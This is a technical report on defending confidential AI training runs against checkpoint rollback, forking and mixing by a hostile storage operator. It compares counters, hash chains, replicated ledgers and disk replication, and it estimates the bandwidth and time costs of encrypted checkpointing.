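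### What these attacks could do to a training run

Rolling the illustrative run back one checkpoint loses 512 GPU-hours of work and looks like an ordinary failure. Rolling it back a day loses 24,576 GPU-hours, but engineers would probably notice the drop in the step count, as long as their monitoring doesn't depend on the operator's machines.

A rollback near the end of training could do more harm with less effort. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests in a late stage that is much shorter than pre-training. If that stage takes six hours, it produces 12 checkpoints. An operator who hides those 12 could cause a deployment job to load the model from before the safety training, and no later training would repair the damage. The same method could undo a correction, such as retraining to remove the effect of poisoned documents.

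Rollback can also reset a privacy budget, the limit on how much a system may reveal about any one person's data. Suppose the data owners allow a total privacy loss of ε = 8 and each released result uses 1. After eight releases, the program refuses a ninth. An operator who restores the state from before the first release can get eight more. Ten rounds of eight give 80 releases, and by simple addition the guarantee weakens from ε = 8 to ε = 80. If all 80 are the same result with fresh noise, averaging them reduces the noise to about a ninth of that in a single release.

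A fork produces a second model from the same state. The operator could let the owner evaluate one copy and then deliver the other. Under differential privacy, both copies use the same privacy budget, but each records only its own use. The copies can also repeat nonces under the same key, unless each copy generates a new key.

A checkpoint that mixes shards saved at different training steps could combine new weights with old optimizer state. The training loss (the model's average error) would probably jump if the steps were far apart, but the damage might go unnoticed if they were close together.

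| Harm | Attack | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted compute | Rollback | Reasoned, although ordinary failures cause the same kind of loss |
| Lost correction or safety training | Rollback | Reasoned |
| Reset privacy budget | Rollback or fork | Reasoned; *MammothDP* explains the rollback attack and demonstrates a related timing leak |
| Second model | Fork | Reasoned |
| Damaged model | Mixing | Reasoned |

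Chu and colleagues did simulate rollbacks, but on a database server. Neither they nor the *MammothDP* researchers attacked a language model's training run.

### Hardware counters

A monotonic counter is a number in a security chip that software can raise but never lower. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes the basic method. Each time a program saves its state, it raises the counter and stores the new value v with the state. After a restart, it reads the counter c and accepts the state only if

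v = c

This check fails if the server crashes after raising the counter but before the state reaches storage. The newest stored state then has v = c − 1, just as it would after a rollback, so the program would report a rollback even though the operator was honest.

Writing the state first avoids the false alarm, but the operator can then crash the program repeatedly and collect several unfinished states that all carry the next counter value. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) adopts a remedy from an earlier system called Ariadne. After every crash, the program raises the counter from c to c + 2, which invalidates any state prepared for c + 1.

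Limited hardware support for trusted counters is a further obstacle. Burke and colleagues note that early versions of SGX included them but that TDX and SEV do not, so a confidential VM has to use a TPM, an HSM or a separate counter service. Intel notes that even its SGX development kit for Linux lacks the counter functions. *CRISP* (2024) uses a protected area in eMMC flash chips, which lasts longer and responds faster than the other off-the-shelf counters the paper compares.

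*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) lists more weaknesses of these counters. Incrementing a counter takes 80 to 250 milliseconds, and constant use wears it out in a few days. Removing the motherboard battery or reinstalling the TEE software often resets it. The worst problem for a training run is that each counter is tied to one machine. If that machine fails, a spare server can't read its counter, so nobody can tell which checkpoint is the latest.

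Moving the counter's value with the program solves this only for planned moves, because a failed server can't send the value. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes a design in which the source machine sends the value along with the rest of the program's state, and the program stops if the destination doesn't load it correctly.

*Trust Management as a Service* (2020) proposes raising the counter once per start instead of once per write, which reduces wear. At startup, the program checks that v = c, raises c and begins work. Only an orderly shutdown makes the two equal again, so the program refuses to start after a crash. That may suit a key service that rarely fails, but the illustrative run crashes every few days.

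### A hash chain in trusted storage

A counter shows how many updates there have been but not what they contained. A hash chain covers both. Starting from h₀ = 0, each new item x extends the chain:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, xₙ)

Changing, dropping or reordering any earlier item changes hₙ. Trusted storage needs to hold only this latest 32-byte value, while the items can stay on an untrusted disk.

*MammothDP*, the decision-tree system mentioned earlier, uses such a chain to protect a privacy budget during training. The chain covers the training data that the owners send. A training call goes as follows:

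1. The program unseals its saved state, which contains the model, the remaining budget and a chain value.
2. It checks that the chain value matches the one in trusted storage, such as a TPM.
3. It extends the chain with the new training data and writes the result to trusted storage.
4. It trains the model.
5. It deducts the privacy cost and seals the new state to disk.

If the program crashes during step 4, trusted storage is one link ahead of the saved state. After the restart, the program extends the old chain with the same data again and continues only if the result matches trusted storage, since any other data would produce a different hash. The program also derives its noise from a fixed seed, so an operator who repeats the call gets the same noise and can't average it out.

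Step 3 comes before training to stop attackers from timing unlimited runs. ElephantDP, an earlier system, updated its record after the computation, so an attacker could start a computation, time it, kill the program before it saved anything, and repeat this indefinitely. *MammothDP* shows that running times can leak information. In a deliberately simple test with training sets of about three records, running time alone revealed an extra record 29% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%.

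Rollback protection added 5 seconds to each training call, mostly for authentication and nonce checks. Sealing took one millisecond. A TPM would still tie the chain to one machine, but the design needs only simple reads and writes, so it should also work with storage that several machines maintain together.

### Counters that several machines keep

*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) has processors keep counters for one another. When one TEE saves its state, it sends the new counter value to the others, which hold it in memory. After a restart, it retrieves the value from them. An attacker can break this protection only by resetting every participating machine. Matetic and colleagues report that an update takes 1 to 2 milliseconds on a fast local network.

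The 128 VMs of the illustrative run could keep counters for one another in this way. That would protect against the failure of one server, but not against an operator who can restart all 128 VMs. Some of the machines keeping counters therefore need to run elsewhere, preferably under a different operator.

Failed counter-keepers also need replacing. According to Angel and colleagues, ROTE has no procedure for adding a replacement or readmitting a machine that has restarted. Their own system, Nimble, does. It provides a ledger to which programs can only add entries, and uses small programs called endorsers, each in a TEE, to keep track of the latest entry. For a checkpoint, it would work like this:

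1. The run writes its shards and manifest to ordinary storage.
2. It sends the manifest's hash to Nimble, with the number it expects the new entry to have.
3. An untrusted server stores the entry and passes it to the endorsers.
4. Each endorser checks that the number is one higher than the last, updates the chain in its memory and signs the result.
5. The run accepts the save once a majority of endorsers have signed.

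After a restart, the run sends a new random number and requests the latest entry. A majority of endorsers must sign that entry together with the random number, so the operator can't replay an old answer. Because any two majorities share at least one endorser, at least one signer has a record of the latest save.

A Nimble endorser has no function for returning to an earlier state. If it crashes, it loses its in-memory state and can't rejoin. To replace a group of endorsers, a majority of the old group sign their final state and erase their signing keys, and the new group checks those signatures before it starts work. If a majority crashes before this happens, Nimble still doesn't accept old data, but the ledger stops permanently and the owner has to start a new one from a saved copy of the last entry.

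Angel and colleagues ran three endorsers in separate Azure data-centre zones. A typical update took under 2.5 milliseconds when the ledger was in memory and 30 to 40 milliseconds when it was in replicated cloud storage, although a few took up to two seconds. They also used a program verifier to prove the safety of the core protocol, assuming that TEEs work as intended. An attacker able to forge attestation reports could enrol fake endorsers, so the owner should apply the same list of approved machines to endorsers as to key release.

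### Replicating the disk

A counter or ledger provides rollback detection, which prevents the program from running on old data but may leave it unable to continue. Chu and colleagues aim for rollback resistance, which also recovers the lost data. Their system, ROLLBACCINE, keeps copies of a whole disk on other machines. It works below the file system, so existing programs need no changes.

ROLLBACCINE's main server encrypts each write, keeps its hash in private memory and sends a copy to a backup server that also runs in a TEE. It waits for the backup only on the minority of writes that must survive a crash. Programs usually mark these by calling fsync, which waits until the data is safely on disk. After a crash, the restarted server gets the hashes from the most up-to-date backup, scans its own disk and replaces every block that doesn't match.

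Forks need a separate defence. The operator could fake a crash, wait for the owner to start a replacement server, and then keep both running. ROLLBACCINE gives every restarted server a new identity, and a small replicated service records which servers are current, so the other servers ignore the replaced one.

With one backup, the system can repair the damage if the operator rolls back one of the two disks. If the operator attacks both servers together, the system can only detect the attack and stop.

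| Test | Result compared with an unprotected disk |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL database | 15% lower throughput, 19% longer delays |
| HDFS file system | At most 5% lower throughput |
| Simulated web server | About the same |
| Simulated mail server, which calls fsync every four operations | 71% lower throughput, delays 2.7 times as long |

The overhead was at most 19%, except on the mail server. Simpler tests that only wrote data showed losses of up to 45%, even without fsync. On operations that change files, ROLLBACCINE was also 208 times as fast as a version of HDFS that uses Nimble. For that comparison, Chu and colleagues made Nimble record every operation separately. Nimble's designers had grouped operations by the hundred, which is faster but leaves a window of tens of milliseconds in which a rollback would go undetected. The speed difference hardly matters for checkpoints, which need one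 ledger entry every half hour.

None of the tests involved model training. Saving a checkpoint is a burst of large writes with few calls to fsync, so it probably resembles the mail server test least. But each server would also have to send its 44 GB to a backup, which takes 35 seconds at the test machines' 10 Gbit/s. Recovery would also be slow. Checking a 600 GB disk took 395 seconds, or about 1.5 GB/s. At that rate, checking a disk that holds one server's shards from 100 checkpoints would take about 49 minutes.

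ROLLBACCINE also protects a disk that belongs to one server, whereas the run's checkpoints are in shared storage. It would fit the key broker better, because the broker's database is small and, if the broker runs in the cloud, just as vulnerable to rollback as the checkpoints.

### Going back on purpose

Training engineers sometimes want to resume from an old checkpoint, often because of a loss spike, in which the model's error suddenly jumps and may not recover. They go back to a checkpoint from before the spike, perhaps lowering the learning rate or skipping the batches that preceded the spike. A system that accepts only the latest checkpoint would block this, but if that restriction can be switched off, an attacker could try to switch it off too.

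Burke and colleagues address the same conflict in software releases, where administrators often need to restore an earlier version. Their system, Rebound, restores the old contents as a new version, so the counter still only rises. If version 7 is faulty and version 5 was good, Rebound creates version 8 with the contents of version 5 and a pointer to where they came from.

The list of old versions also needs protection. If an administrator looks for a good version in a list supplied by the storage operator, the operator can return an old list that was correctly signed at the time and steer the administrator towards a version with a known flaw. Rebound therefore checks the list of versions, the named snapshots and the log against a single hash tied to the latest counter value. Administrators can also bar a version permanently by adding a record that nobody can remove.

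The same idea works for checkpoints. The log below is a design for the illustrative run, with one line per event.

| Entry | Event | Step | Checkpoint | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 901 | Save | 120,000 | A | Training VMs |
| 902 | Save | 120,500 | B | Training VMs |
| 903 | Save | 121,000 | C | Training VMs |
| 904 | Return to A after a loss spike | 120,000 | A | Two of three organisations |
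| 905 | Bar B and C | | | Two of three organisations |
| 906 | Start with a new restart number | 120,000 | A | Broker |
| 907 | Save | 120,500 | D | Training VMs |

Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, and a trusted service keeps the latest hash. B and D both come from step 120,500, so telling which is current requires the entry number, which never goes down.

To return to A, the engineers choose it from a list they have checked against entry 903. Two organisations sign a request containing A's hash, the reason and the number 903. The broker checks the signatures, confirms that nobody has barred A, and adds the entry to the log only if 903 is still the latest. An operator who keeps a copy of the request can't reuse it later, because 903 will no longer be the latest entry. If the engineers want to skip some data, the request should also include the new position.

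When a run returns to an earlier checkpoint, the restart number, the list of barred checkpoints and the privacy budget already used must not go back with the weights. For example, if the run had used ε = 3.0 at checkpoint A and 3.2 at C, it must continue from 3.2 after returning to A. These values therefore belong in the log, and the copies in the checkpoint are only for reference. A run with a privacy budget should also follow *MammothDP*'s order by recording how much of the budget the next stretch of training will use before that stretch begins.

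If a checkpoint is damaged, the restart procedure lets the run fall back by one checkpoint without waiting for a person's approval. The log should record each fallback, and the broker should refuse a second until the run has saved a new checkpoint. An operator could still stall the run by damaging every new checkpoint, but the log would show the repeated fallbacks, and the owner could move the run elsewhere.

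The log can't prevent bad decisions by people authorized to make them. Burke and colleagues point out that a compromised administrator can still order a harmful rollback but can't hide it. They suggest requiring two of three approvals for destructive commands, but their prototype doesn't implement this.

Rebound was tested on software builds, not training. It added less than a second to rollbacks that took about 20 seconds, and about 10 seconds to a build of 220 seconds. With a history of 100 releases, each operation took 0.5 to 1 second per object. At that rate, logging one checkpoint would take 9 to 17 minutes if every shard were a separate object. The training log avoids this by treating the whole manifest as one object.

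### One small record per checkpoint

A save entry holds two 32-byte hashes, a 64-byte signature and a few numbers, which add up to less than 200 bytes. Entries for the 2,592 checkpoints of a 54-day run would take about 520 KB. If the manifest contains a hash of every shard, as suggested earlier, each entry identifies the exact contents of its 5.67 TB checkpoint.

The run writes one entry every 1,800 seconds, so even a slow service is fast enough:

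| Method | Time per record | Share of the interval between saves |
|---|---|---|
| Nimble with cloud storage, typical | 40 ms | 0.002% |
| SGX counter, slowest | 250 ms | 0.014% |
| Nimble with cloud storage, worst cases | 2 s | 0.11% |
| *MammothDP*'s rollback protection | 5 s | 0.28% |

Training can continue in the meantime, so the actual delay is even shorter. Protecting every frame separately would take almost 16 days per checkpoint, at 250 milliseconds for each of 5.41 million frames.

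Wear also stops being a problem. A counter that fails after three days of constant use, at 250 milliseconds per increment, can handle about a million increments. At 48 increments a day, it would last 59 years.

The run writes the checkpoint, then the log entry, and only then deletes old checkpoints. If it crashes between the first two steps, storage holds a complete checkpoint that the log doesn't list. Angel and colleagues handle this by storing the signed entry beside the data, so the restarted program can finish adding it to the log. The run can do the same and then add its start entry, which uses up the next number. The log then rejects any other unfinished entry that the operator has kept, because its number is outdated. This has the same effect as Ariadne's double increment.

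The start entry also limits forks. If the operator secretly keeps an old copy of the run going after a new one has started, the old copy's next save will need an entry number that the new copy has already taken. The log rejects the save, and the old copy has to stop. It can train for up to half an hour before then.

A lease, a permission that expires unless the holder renews it, would shorten the overlap. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) cites T-Lease, a system that provides leases inside TEEs. Leases depend on a clock the host can't change. Intel notes that SGX programs on Linux servers can't get trusted time from the chip, so some cloud providers use a remote time source.

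The simplest place to keep the log is the key broker on the owner's premises. Every restart already contacts the broker, and the storage operator cannot access its disk. Evaluation and deployment jobs should also request the current checkpoint from the broker, with a new random number in each request, because a rollback at deployment could restore a version of the model without its safety training.

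An owner can also roll back the log by accident. If an administrator restores the broker from last night's backup, the log loses all entries made since then, and the broker accepts yesterday's checkpoint as the latest. To prevent this, the broker should send each entry to a second site before confirming it. After a restore, it should compare the two copies before releasing any key.

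## Measuring and reducing the bandwidth cost

A checkpoint passes through several stages between the GPU and the disk, and each stage has its own speed limit. A good checkpoint library runs the stages at the same time, encrypting one piece while the previous one crosses the network. If stage i would take tᵢ by itself, the whole save takes

one stage after another: t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄

overlapped: about max(t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄)

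Encryption makes an overlapped save longer only if it creates a new slowest stage. The table gives estimates for each stage on one server of the illustrative run. The GPU rate comes from Asad and Grunseid, the encryption rate from Sommer and colleagues, and the network rate from *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024), a study of Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The file system rate of 200 GB/s is an assumption.

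| Stage | Rate per server | Time for 44 GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPU to the VM's private memory, eight GPUs at 10.7 GB/s | 86 GB/s | 0.5 s |
| Encryption for storage, eight cores at 4.2 GB/s | 34 GB/s | 1.3 s |
| VM to the network, through a bounce buffer | 15 GB/s | 3.0 s |
| File system, 200 GB/s shared by 128 servers | 1.6 GB/s | 28 s |

The stages take about 33 seconds when run one after another, compared with about 30 seconds on an unprotected cluster. When they overlap, they take 28 seconds on either cluster, because the file system is by far the slowest stage. Fast enough storage would change this. 128 servers can send 1.9 TB/s at 15 GB/s each, so Argonne's Lustre system would still be the limit at 650 GB/s, but its 30 TB/s DAOS system would not.

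### Copying the state out of the GPU

Asad and Grunseid published their measurements in June 2026. They used a single server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and ran each test on the same disks with protection on and off. Both work for Confidential AI, whose sales benefit if the overhead looks small, though they report some large slowdowns. They did not measure checkpoint writes.

In confidential mode, one GPU received data from the host at 10.2 GB/s and sent data back at 10.7 GB/s. More threads didn't help, because the driver encrypts each GPU's traffic on one processor core, which can encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s. With 16 threads, transfers to the GPU slowed to 5.4 GB/s and transfers from it to 9.8 GB/s. A restarting run should therefore load each GPU from a single thread.

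At 10.7 GB/s, copying one GPU's 5.5 GB takes 0.52 seconds. The paper gives 51.6 GB/s for an unprotected transfer to the GPU. If transfers from the GPU are as fast, the same copy takes 0.11 seconds without protection. Elsewhere, the paper gives only 3.5 GB/s for protected transfers and doesn't explain the difference. At that rate, the copy would take 1.6 seconds, far less than the 28 seconds for the file system.

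The size of each transfer matters more, because every encryption call has a fixed setup time of 3 to 6 microseconds.

| Size of each transfer | Measured rate | Time to copy 5.5 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s | 43 s |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | 3.0 s |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | 0.8 s |
| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s | 0.6 s |

A model has many small tensors, and copying them one by one could make this the slowest stage. The library should first gather them into large blocks in GPU memory, then cut the blocks into 1 MiB frames after they reach the VM. The encryption software also affects the rate, and NVIDIA recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer, which uses the processor's AVX-512 instructions to encrypt faster.

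### The larger cost is in training itself

Confidential mode made training on the eight GPUs 11 to 13% slower at 16-bit precision. A training step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95 for a 41-billion-parameter model, and 2.40 seconds instead of 2.16 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. With 8-bit arithmetic, the 41-billion-parameter model trained 24% slower. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the slowdown to encrypted traffic between the GPUs and none of it to storage.

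Their server had no other servers to exchange data with, whereas each server in the illustrative run has 127. On ordinary clusters, GPUs in different servers use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* of November 2025 lists it as unsupported in confidential mode. NVIDIA's driver release notes from August 2025 list it as incompatible, separately from features that a later release might enable. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid still found it blocked. Data must therefore go from the GPU to its own CPU, then to the other server's CPU and finally to the other GPU.

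This could slow training far more than it slows checkpoints. Suppose the run trains eight copies of the model, each spread over 128 GPUs, and the copies average their 16-bit gradients at every step. Each GPU holds 810 GB ÷ 128 = 6.3 GB of gradients. The usual ring method, in which each GPU passes pieces to the next, sends

2 × 7/8 × 6.3 GB ≈ 11 GB per GPU

That is 89 GB per server at every step, twice the size of the server's checkpoint. Moving it at 15 GB/s would take almost six seconds, although some of that time can overlap with computation. The 11 to 13% figure is therefore probably too low for a run on many servers, and the owner should measure this traffic before worrying about storage.

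The restriction affects checkpoints less, because the CPU has to encrypt them for storage anyway. But it does rule out the fastest form of NVIDIA's checkpoint compression, in which the GPU compresses the data and GPUDirect Storage writes it straight to a drive.

### Bounce buffers for disk and network traffic

On its way to storage, every encrypted shard also passes through the kernel's bounce buffer. The extra copy uses processor time and memory bandwidth.

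Misono and colleagues measured this on an Intel server by sending TCP traffic between a VM and its host. They also forced an ordinary VM to use bounce buffers, to separate the overhead of copying from TDX's other overheads. The faster settings use vhost, a Linux feature that handles the virtual network card in the host's kernel.

| VM and network setting | Throughput | Time to send 44 GB |
|---|---|---|
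| Ordinary VM with vhost | 302 Gbit/s | 1.2 s |
| Ordinary VM with vhost and forced bounce buffers | 130 Gbit/s | 2.7 s |
| TDX VM with vhost | 120 Gbit/s | 3.0 s |
| TDX VM without vhost | 20 Gbit/s | 18 s |

Bounce buffers alone cut throughput by 57%, and adding TDX raised the loss to 60%, so nearly all the loss comes from copying. The last row matters more in practice because an ordinary VM without vhost also reached only 20 Gbit/s, and an owner could easily blame encryption for a slowdown caused by this network setting. At that rate, all 128 servers together could send about 315 GB/s, less than half of what Argonne's Lustre system can accept.

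On an AMD server the loss was only 21%, but the confidential VM used all of its processor time, while the ordinary VM used about 40%. Spare processor capacity can absorb the extra work of copying, but a training server has less of it during a save because it is also encrypting GPU traffic and stored frames. None of the test traffic went through a physical network card, so the results indicate the overhead of copying but don't predict the loss on a real cluster.

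Bounce buffers seem to reduce disk bandwidth little until the storage is fast enough for copying to become the bottleneck. When Misono and colleagues tested one NVMe drive, average bandwidth was 4.6% lower in the AMD confidential VM and 9.7% higher in the Intel one, but they note that the test never reached the maximum drive speed or kept the processor busy. They cite one study that found a 47% loss on disk traffic, and another in which a confidential VM with 24 local drives managed half the usual number of operations per second. The fast drive in Sommer and colleagues' tests also lost half its read speed.

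Confidential VMs also lose throughput when a virtual processor runs out of work, because it hands control to the host and this switch takes longer under TDX. In a test with many small network packets, throughput fell from 5.5 to 1.0 Gbit/s. Polling, in which the processor keeps checking for work instead of going to sleep, raised it to 3.9 Gbit/s but used more processor time. A checkpoint library can avoid most of the slowdown by keeping several large writes in progress at once.

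Confidential VMs also took up to 92% longer to allocate memory for the first time. The library should therefore allocate its 44 GB staging buffer when the run starts and reuse it for every save.

Software can remove the extra copy by encrypting data directly into the bounce buffer. Bifrost, described by Misono and colleagues, does this for network traffic, and CVM-Store does it for a local drive. A checkpoint library that writes ordinary files can't do this, because the file system and the kernel control when the data is copied.

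### What storage encryption adds

Published tests of encrypted storage mostly use one machine and one drive. At the speeds Sommer and colleagues measured in a confidential VM, a server would read its 44 GB in 6.7 seconds without dm-crypt and 10.8 seconds with it. Both times are well under the 28 seconds for the shared file system.

The bandwidth lost on writes depends more on the design. Chrapek and colleagues lost at most 3% on large writes when the network card did the encryption. Chu and colleagues lost up to 45% in write-only tests, but their system also copies the disk to another machine.

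None of these tests covers fscrypt on a shared Lustre file system with confidential VMs as clients. fscrypt uses the same cipher as dm-crypt, so it probably needs a similar amount of processor time per byte, but this is a guess. The owner would have to test on the actual cluster how the file system behaves when 128 encrypting clients write at once.

### What trusted device I/O would change

Trusted device I/O, which gives an approved device direct access to a confidential VM's private memory, combines two standards: TDISP, which covers how the VM comes to trust a device, and IDE, which encrypts traffic on the PCIe link. AMD (2023) describes how its version, SEV-TIO, works:

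1. The CPU's security processor opens an encrypted control channel to the device and agrees on keys for the link.
2. The device locks its configuration, so the host can no longer change it.
3. The VM checks the device's certificate, a report on its firmware and settings, and a map of its control registers.
4. If the VM accepts the device, the security processor records which VM it belongs to in a table that the hypervisor can't change.
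5. The device reads and writes the VM's private memory directly, and the hardware checks its access against the table.

For the GPU, this would remove the bounce buffer and the limit of one encrypting core. If the copy then ran at the unprotected speed, each checkpoint would take about 0.4 seconds less. Asad and Grunseid expect a larger benefit where the GPU and the network card both support TDISP, because GPUDirect RDMA could then work inside the trust boundary. That would mainly help gradient traffic between servers.

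AMD points out that traffic that software has already encrypted needs no special support from the device. A checkpoint encrypted in the library is already safe in a bounce buffer, so a trusted network card would only make storage faster, by avoiding the copy through that buffer. The card can't replace encryption in the library unless it encrypts the stored data itself, because IDE protects only the link between the CPU and the card.

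Hardware support arrived before the software. Intel employee AnandP announced in *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6* that many Xeon 6 processors support Intel's version, TDX Connect, for GPUs, network cards and drives. AnandP expected operating systems and devices to be ready later in 2025. But in June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary support was not yet shipping for their Xeon 6 server's combination of hardware and drivers. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU must support IDE traffic.

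As an intermediate step, Linux developers have worked on assigning a physical device to a confidential VM while limiting the device to unprotected memory (Gao, 2025, *Shared device assignment*). The VM can then use the device much as an ordinary VM would, but it still needs bounce buffers.

NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin, has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs per rack, with a 1.8 TB/s link between each CPU and its GPUs, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* puts this at seven times the speed of PCIe Gen 6. Each CPU serves two GPUs, whose shards total 11 GB. Copying them over the link would take about 9 milliseconds if encryption doesn't slow it, because the CPU's memory is limited to 1.2 TB/s.

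But the link ends at the CPU, so writing to a 200 GB/s file system would still take 28 seconds. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) describes a network processor in the rack, BlueField-4, that takes over networking, storage and security work from the CPUs. BlueField-4 could be a suitable place to encrypt stored data. On its product page, NVIDIA promises near-unencrypted performance for the rack but gives no storage figures and doesn't mention GPUDirect RDMA.

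### What a pause costs the run

If training stops during a save, the Young/Daly formula shows what a longer pause costs. Suppose the mean time between failures, M, is 50 hours, or 180,000 seconds, which is between the rates that Lablup and Meta's figures imply for the illustrative run. With a pause δ of 28 seconds, the best interval T and the loss are

T = √(2 × 28 × 180,000) ≈ 3,175 s, or 53 minutes

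loss = √(2 × 28 ÷ 180,000) ≈ 1.8%

If encryption doubled the pause to 56 seconds, the best interval between saves would be 75 minutes and the loss would be 2.5%. If the run kept saving every 30 minutes, its loss would rise from 2.1% to 3.6%.

The failure rate matters as much as the pause. *GoCkpt* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a Meta run that trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 992 GPUs, almost as many as in the illustrative run. It restarted at least 105 times in 33 days, on average about once every 7.5 hours.

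| Mean time between failures | 0.52 s pause | 28 s pause | 56 s pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 hours | 0.6% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| 26 hours | 0.3% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50 hours | 0.2% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 82 hours | 0.2% | 1.4% | 2.0% |

Zhang and colleagues derive the same interval and add the time L that each restart takes to load a checkpoint:

loss = √(2δ/M) + L/M

If the whole restart takes 4.3 minutes, the second term is 0.14%. If loading is as slow as on Lablup's cluster and the restart takes 35 minutes, the term rises to 1.2%, which is more than the overhead added by doubling the pause. An owner with little time for tuning may gain more from faster loading than from faster encryption.

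### Writing in the background

Asynchronous checkpointing is by far the most effective remedy. It pauses training only while copying the state to the VM's memory, or not at all, and encrypts and writes the state afterwards. For the illustrative run, this cuts the direct pause from 28 seconds to at most 0.52 seconds.

Confidential mode can undo part of the benefit. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that many copies between the CPU and GPU become effectively synchronous, even when the program requests them in the background, so the thread that starts a copy waits for it to finish. If that thread also submits the GPU's work, the GPU soon runs out of work.

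Asad and Grunseid found that throughput fell by 34 to 39% on one inference system that copied a result back after every step. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread brought the loss under 1% in most tests. A training run copies its state only once every half hour, so the effect is much smaller, but the checkpoint library should still use a worker thread.

The background work also competes with training for processor cores and the network. Suppose training runs 10% slower during the 28 seconds of writing. The save then costs as much as a pause of

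0.52 + 0.1 × 28 ≈ 3.4 s

The value of δ should be this effective pause. With a save every 30 minutes, the run loses 0.7% of its time, including repeated work after failures. Saving about every 18 minutes would minimize the loss, but only to 0.6%, and the run would write almost two-thirds more data. Failures during a write waste slightly more time because the new checkpoint is not yet usable, but that adds less than 0.02%.

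GoCkpt, the system by Zhang and colleagues, spreads the copy over several training steps. With three parts, it works as follows:

1. During the first step, it copies part A of the state to the CPU.
2. During the second, it copies part B, together with the gradients that update part A.
3. During the third, it copies part C, with the gradients that update parts A and B.
4. The CPU applies those gradients to the older parts, so that all three match the same training step.

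Zhang and colleagues report up to 38.4% higher throughput than with ordinary asynchronous checkpoints, and a 4.8% gain over the best method that overlaps the copy with a single step. The illustrative run would gain little, because its half-second copy fits inside one step if steps last several seconds. GoCkpt would also have to move 16 bytes per parameter instead of 14 over the slow encrypted link. GoCkpt makes more sense when each GPU holds more state. If the same model ran on 128 GPUs, each would have to copy 44 GB, which would take 4.1 seconds.

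### Keeping copies in other servers' memory

A server can also keep a copy of its state in another confidential VM's encrypted memory, so a replacement server can recover without reading from storage. Zhang and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM run took memory snapshots every ten minutes and saved to storage less often.

Each server would need at least another 44 GB of memory for its partner's copy, and twice that if it must keep the old copy until the new one is complete. At an assumed 5 GB/s per server, sending a copy takes nine seconds.

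The run still needs encrypted checkpoints in storage, and the interval between them determines how much work it loses if a power cut or a hostile operator restarts every VM at once.

### Writing less data

NVIDIA's gANS method compresses 16-bit data on the GPU at about 530 GB/s, so compression takes almost no time. It would shrink the illustrative checkpoint by an estimated 11%, shortening the write from 28 to 25 seconds. NVIDIA warns that the more common ZSTD method, at 16 GB/s, can become the slowest stage when storage is fast, but its calculation uses one compressor for the whole checkpoint. If 1,024 GPUs each compressed their own 5.5 GB, ZSTD would take about 0.35 seconds.

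A simpler way to save bandwidth is to leave out the 16-bit weights, which the run can recompute from the 32-bit copy. This reduces the checkpoint from 14 to 12 bytes per parameter, or from 5.67 to 4.86 TB, and shortens the write to 24 seconds. It saves slightly more than compression and adds no new code that handles the data. But an evaluation job, which needs only the 16-bit weights, would have to read twice as many bytes and convert them.

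Saving less often also reduces traffic, but it is a poor option for a run that already writes checkpoints in the background. The table compares the options for a run that fails once every 50 hours. For the memory copies, we assume that one failure in ten requires the checkpoint in storage and that sending a copy also slows training by 10%.

| Method | Interval between saves to storage | Time lost | Written per day |
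|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | 53 minutes | 1.8% | 154 TB |
| Stop and wait, with compression | 50 minutes | 1.7% | 145 TB |
| Stop and wait, without the 16-bit weights | 49 minutes | 1.6% | 142 TB |
| Asynchronous | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 272 TB |
| Asynchronous, fewer saves | 2 hours | 2.0% | 68 TB |
| Asynchronous, with memory copies every 10 minutes | 2 hours | 0.6% | 68 TB |

At the $4.40 per GPU-hour that NVIDIA uses, 1% of the illustrative run's time costs about $32,000 a month. Writing checkpoints asynchronously instead of making training wait would save about $36,000 a month, and compression alone would save about $3,000. Memory copies save little time compared with asynchronous saves every half hour, but they cut storage traffic to a quarter. They are worth the extra complexity mainly where storage bandwidth is scarce or failures are frequent.

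### A paired test plan

The estimates above combine results from different machines, so the owner should check them on the actual cluster, using pairs of runs that differ in only one setting. Asad and Grunseid's comparisons come close to this, but they change the GPU's confidential mode and the type of VM together. Testing storage without GPUs first, as Misono and colleagues did, lets the owner separate the effects.

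| Setting to change | What to measure | Estimate for the illustrative run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VM without and with forced bounce buffers, no GPU | Time to write 44 GB from memory, and processor use | Same time at 1.6 GB/s, but more processor use |
| Forced bounce buffers in an ordinary VM, then a confidential VM | The same | Little further change |
| Library encryption off, then on, in the confidential VM | The same | Same time if the stages overlap, with about 11 core-seconds of extra work |
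| Confidential mode off, then on, for the VM and its GPUs together | Time to copy 5.5 GB from each of eight GPUs at once | 0.1 s, then 0.5 s |
| One server writing, then all 128 | Rate per server | Falls to 1.6 GB/s |
| Waiting for storage, then writing in the background | Training time lost per save | 28 s, then 3.4 s |
| Compression off, then on | Training time lost, and bytes written | 11% fewer bytes |

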